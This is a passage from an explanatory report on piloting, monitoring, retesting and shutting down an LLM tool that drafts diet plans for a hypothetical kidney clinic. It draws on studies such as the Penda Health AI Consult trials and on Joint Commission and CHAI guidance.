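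| Wider use, 150 drafts a week and then 500 | 300 approved plans in a row without a serious error | The same measures every week | Clinical director | An injury linked to a plan, or more drafts than staff have time to review (back to the pilot) |

Neither the supplier nor whoever chose the tool should have a vote in these decisions, because both have a reason to want it to pass.

During the pilot, a second dietitian reads each approved plan before the patient gets it. At 50 drafts a week, the clinic needs at least six weeks to collect 300 plans. If its dietitians missed errors as often as the physicians in Biro's study, about 12 of those plans would contain a serious error, and the tool would stay in the pilot.

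### A test environment for patient messages

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (Gleason, 2026) describes a test environment at Johns Hopkins University for tools that sort and answer patients' messages. Staff could try different prompts on 6,941 real messages from 497 patients without touching the live record system. Software masked names, dates and contact details before GPT-4.1 received a message. In a check of 110 items, the masking caught 95.1% of the identifiers and missed four, so the team kept treating every message as protected health information.

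The software also masked some words that identified nobody, including names of medicines. This would make a test of a diet tool unreliable, because if the masking removed "warfarin", the model would seem to have missed a drug that was not in its input. The invented clinic should compare a sample of masked records with the originals before attributing such an omission to the model.

Gleason reports no accuracy results and no live use, so the paper shows only that a hospital can build such an environment. The clinicians who tried it asked for more of each patient's background on the screen, a problem that is easier to address before launch than after. Processing cost at most about 4.4 cents a message. Diet prompts are longer, but even at ten times that price the clinic could run 1,000 test cases for $440, which is less than it would cost to have dietitians read the results.

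### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose dietitians check $n$ cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or five serious errors a week at the invented clinic. To lower the limit to one a week, the clinic would need 1,500 clean cases, which would take 250 hours to check at ten minutes each. If it found one error among 300 cases, the limit would be about 1.6%, or eight a week.

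This rule suits approved plans, or one kind of error that should almost never happen, such as another patient's results appearing in a draft. It doesn't suit unreviewed drafts as a whole, because with 6% of them faulty, the clinic would practically never see 300 in a row without a fault.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2%, or ten a week. And it assumes that the cases are independent, so 300 plans for 60 patients with five visits each are weaker evidence than plans for 300 different patients.

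Errors that affect only a few patients are harder to detect in a small pilot. Among 300 patients at the clinic, only about 15 take warfarin. Even if all 15 of their plans are sound, the true error rate for patients on warfarin could still be as high as 18%. If one patient in 400 takes lithium, there is a 47% chance that a 300-patient pilot includes nobody who does.

The clinic can write as many cases as it likes for patients in rare groups in the test environment, but these cover only the dangers that someone thought of. It could also keep writing these patients' plans by hand at first, or have a second dietitian read every plan for them long after the pilot ends.

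### Edits and missing questions

A pilot will show how much dietitians change the drafts, but the Dartmouth study suggests that this number is hard to interpret. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft*, compared LLM drafts with replies that clinicians had written to patients' messages. They began with 146,000 conversations, the figure that news coverage repeated, but used about 144,000 for training and tested the models on 700 cases. Their score for a draft is

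$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$

where $M$ is the content that matches the clinician's reply, $A$ is what the clinician would have to add and $D$ is what they would have to delete. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a cut of about a quarter in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24. Much of the editing must therefore reflect differences between clinicians, because the draft from a qualified colleague needed as much of it as the best model's.

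The more worrying result for a diet tool is that models without special training asked far fewer questions than clinicians. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% of the models' drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives an example from the study. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt sick, and the draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

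Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on examples built around such themes, and the share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 29%, so training can at least partly fix the fault. The clinic's pilot should count how many drafts ought to have been questions to the patient.

Nobody used these drafts in live care, so the study can't show whether they save time. In live pilots, drafted replies have not consistently saved time, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The clinic should time its own reviews instead of relying on a supplier's estimate.

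### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, took a tool through similar stages and had better results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can overrule it.

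Penda began in 2024 with a version that clinicians had to call up themselves. Its quality team audited 100 random cases, could assess 99, and judged none of the model's answers harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% could still have been harmful. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored sound advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes, and its staff tried to make it fail before release. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians saw the tool's signals, while it ran silently for the other half.

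The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. About a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

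A later randomised trial gives reason for caution in assuming that fewer errors lead to better outcomes for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 Penda patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is also consistent with no effect. Experts gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

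The researchers also found no significant difference in malnutrition diagnoses or referrals to a nutritionist among young children. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic with 4,000 patients therefore can't show from its own data that its tool prevents deaths and admissions, or rule out that it slightly increases them.

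### What Penda did differently

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal to measure whether clinicians acted on the tool's warnings. The share began at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it. Staff who sat with clinicians at work found that the signals often came too slowly to be useful. Testing had not revealed this delay because fewer people were using the system then. Engineers fixed the delay, and experienced colleagues coached clinicians who ignored warnings. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

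Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 13% once the coaching began. Penda improved the software and the coaching at about the same time, so Korom and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two.

The order of work probably mattered too. At Penda, the clinician made a decision and the model then checked it for problems, so if the clinician ignored the model, the patient got the same care as without it. At the invented clinic, the dietitian starts with the model's plan, and if she doesn't review it carefully, its errors reach the patient. For its most complicated patients, the clinic could try Penda's order, with the dietitian writing the plan and the tool checking it.

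That would give up most of the time saved, and people can ignore a checker. In the trial, experts rated 92% of 1,000 red-signal answers as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases.

Penda's experience also shows a problem with running a tool silently, with its output hidden from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain died after the tool had logged several red warnings that the clinician could not see. The reviewers thought that showing the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care. The invented clinic should have someone read its silent drafts within a day and tell the treating dietitian about any urgent fact she has overlooked, such as a warfarin prescription.

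A nutrition tool with a similar record would be a better guide than Penda's tool. The diet chatbot in Li, Balloccu and colleagues' trial did not recommend meals, so it is not a precedent for drafting kidney diets. The clinic should ask suppliers for results from silent running and supervised pilots, including the number of cases, and treat any tool without such results as untried.

### What to watch after the start

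The clinic needs several measures once the tool is in wider use, because each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What the clinic counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | Rejected drafts per week, by reason | Faults that nobody noticed |
| Edits | Drafts in which a dietitian changed a food, an amount or a limit, leaving out changes of wording | Whether the edit removed the danger |
| Complaints | Patients who report a problem with a plan | Patients who quietly stop following it |
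| Harm reports | Injuries and near misses | Harm that looks like the disease getting worse |
| Blood tests | Patients whose potassium rises above their limit after a new plan | Whether the plan or something else caused the rise |
| Fixed test cases | Failures on the same 100 cases every month | Dangers that the cases do not include |

Harm reports alone are a poor guide to safety. Any member of Penda's staff could file one, but they filed only 12 in ten weeks. Physician raters found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits they examined.

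An LLM could score every plan, and Li, Li and colleagues consider automated scoring essential for continuous monitoring. However, the scores may overstate the tool's benefit. Treatment errors at Penda fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings of visits, compared with 12.7% according to physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that notes clinicians had adapted to one LLM may have received better ratings from another. The clinic could use such scores to choose which plans a dietitian should reread, but not to estimate its error rate.

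### Low rejection rates and the 15% threshold

A low rejection rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the dietitians have stopped reading them closely. To tell which, the clinic needs to measure how many planted errors the dietitians catch and have a second reader check a random sample of approved plans. If the dietitians catch most of the planted errors and the second reader finds little wrong, the low rejection rate suggests that the drafts are good.

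Li, Akhtar and colleagues suggest a formal review when people override an LLM more than 15% of the time. They offer the figure as an example, for LLMs that grade other models' output, and give no data to support it. It would work badly for diet plans. Suppose two clinics each receive 500 drafts a week, 30 of them faulty:

- At one clinic, dietitians catch 35% of the faulty drafts and leave every sound one alone. They override 2% of drafts, and about 20 faulty plans reach patients.
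- At the other, dietitians catch 90% of the faulty drafts and adjust a fifth of the sound ones to suit patients' tastes. They override 24%, and three faulty plans reach patients.

The 15% threshold would trigger a review only at the second clinic, even though that clinic is much safer. A high rate deserves attention because the tool may be wasting everyone's time, but a threshold with no lower limit misses low rates, which can indicate a more dangerous problem.

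A clinic can instead compare each week with its own normal rate, as Li, Akhtar and colleagues also recommend. If dietitians usually reject a share $\bar{p}$ of $n$ drafts, about 99.7% of weeks should fall within

$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$

With a usual rejection rate of 8% and 500 drafts, the range is 4.4% to 11.6%, or 22 to 58 rejections. If the number falls outside that range, someone should find out why.

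Even tracking why dietitians reject drafts will miss small changes in rare errors. Suppose a model update doubles the number of drafts that ignore warfarin from two a week to four, and dietitians catch a quarter of them. Rejections for that reason would rise from one a fortnight to one a week, and the clinic might not notice for months. The clinic therefore has to look for such faults before the update goes live.

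### Retesting after a change

The clinic should retest the tool after any change that could affect a plan or its review, including changes that don't involve the model.

| Change | Test before the change takes effect |
|---|---|
| New model release | Run all fixed cases three times, then run the new release silently for a week beside the old one |
| New prompt template or clinic rule | Run all fixed cases |
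| New guideline or food database | Run the cases that use the changed passages or foods, and recalculate their totals |
| New link to the health record | Compare 50 copied results, with their dates, against the originals |
| New review screen | Measure the detection rate again with planted errors |

Permissions also need testing after every update. During the Penda trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool until staff noticed and corrected it.

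Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend fixing the model's version, rerunning the full set of tests before any update, and raising an alert when results on the fixed test cases shift by more than 5% from their usual level. For diet plans, 5% is too loose a threshold because it would allow five new failures in 100 cases, and one of them could be a recommendation of starfruit to a patient with kidney disease. Any new failure of that kind should block the update, however much the average result improves.

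The clinic can do this only if it knows a change is coming. Its contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days, and continued access to the old release until the new one passes. The host will eventually retire the old model, and if the replacement still fails by then, the clinic has to work without the tool.

### Incidents, shutdown and work by hand

When a plan may have hurt someone, the clinic's staff should already know what to do:

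1. Treat the patient and tell them to stop following the plan.
2. Stop the tool if the fault could affect other patients.
3. Save the log entries, search for other plans with the same fault and call those patients.
4. Find out whether the tool caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or gave a warning that staff missed. Penda asked similar questions about each of its safety reports.
5. Tell the supplier, and any authority that the law requires.
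6. Add the case to the fixed tests, repair the fault and retest before a named person restarts the tool.

Clinics should record near misses in the same way as errors that harm patients. If a dietitian catches a draft recommendation that doesn't account for a patient's warfarin, the patient is unharmed, but a colleague might approve the next draft with the same error.

The tool should be stopped before anyone investigates if, for example, another patient's data appears in a draft, the health record fails to copy or the log stops recording.

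Stopping the tool is easier if the clinic can cope without it, but its dietitians could write only a fifth of the usual number of plans by hand. They spend 33 hours a week on reviews, which would be enough time to write 100 plans at 20 minutes each. New patients would come first, along with those who have a high potassium result or have just started warfarin or insulin. Other patients could stay on their current plan if the fault did not affect it and their health and medicines have not changed. The clinic could practise by turning the tool off for a day every few months, which would also show whether its dietitians can still write a kidney diet unaided.

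### Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) support much of this in their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises buyers to ask how the supplier tested the tool and whether the supplier will validate it on a sample that resembles their own patients. It also advises organisations to monitor tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to agree with suppliers on how they will be told about model changes. The guidance encourages confidential reporting of AI-related incidents to an independent body. That body could then connect cases from several clinics that the makers of exempt software do not have to report to the FDA.

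The guidance is voluntary and sets no error rates or sample sizes. In June 2026 the Joint Commission followed it with a certification programme, which is also voluntary and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A supplier therefore can't present its hospital customers' certificates as evidence that its tool is safe. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the certification as for hospitals and health systems, so an independent kidney clinic may not be eligible. CHAI also released more detailed playbooks covering risk assessment and supplier oversight, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.

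Small organisations may struggle to do the testing at all. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. It warns that smaller hospitals are more likely to trust the supplier's assurances. A clinic with four dietitians could share hard cases and results with similar clinics, but it can't assume that its detection rate will match theirs, because the rate depends on each clinic's staff, screen and workload.

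### Go-live checklist

The hypothetical clinic should not move from the pilot to wider use until it has all of this evidence on file.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A written analysis of whether the tool is a medical device, and signed contracts with the supplier and the model's host |
| Access control | Results of attempts to open forbidden records through the tool, including records of patients with the same surname |
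| Current data | A comparison of the results and medicine lists in the tool with the live record, and proof that a failed copy stops new drafts |
| Automatic checks | Results for each hard case, including warfarin, lithium, pregnancy and past eating disorders |
| Accuracy on local patients | The number of silent drafts read, the serious errors found and the 95% upper limit for each dangerous kind |
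| Human review | The detection rate from planted errors with its margin of error, and the physician's signed acceptance of the number of faulty plans likely to reach patients |
| Time to review | Measured minutes per draft, and a staff rota with enough hours for the planned number |
| Audit trail | One recommendation from the pilot that someone outside the team reconstructed from the log alone |
| Monitoring | The usual rejection rate with upper and lower limits, and the name of whoever checks it each week |
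| Change control | The supplier's agreement to give notice, and the fixed test cases with their latest results |
| Incidents and shutdown | A record of a drill in which a dietitian stopped the tool and staff found every affected patient |
| Work without the tool | The number of plans staff wrote by hand on a practice day, and the order in which patients would get them |
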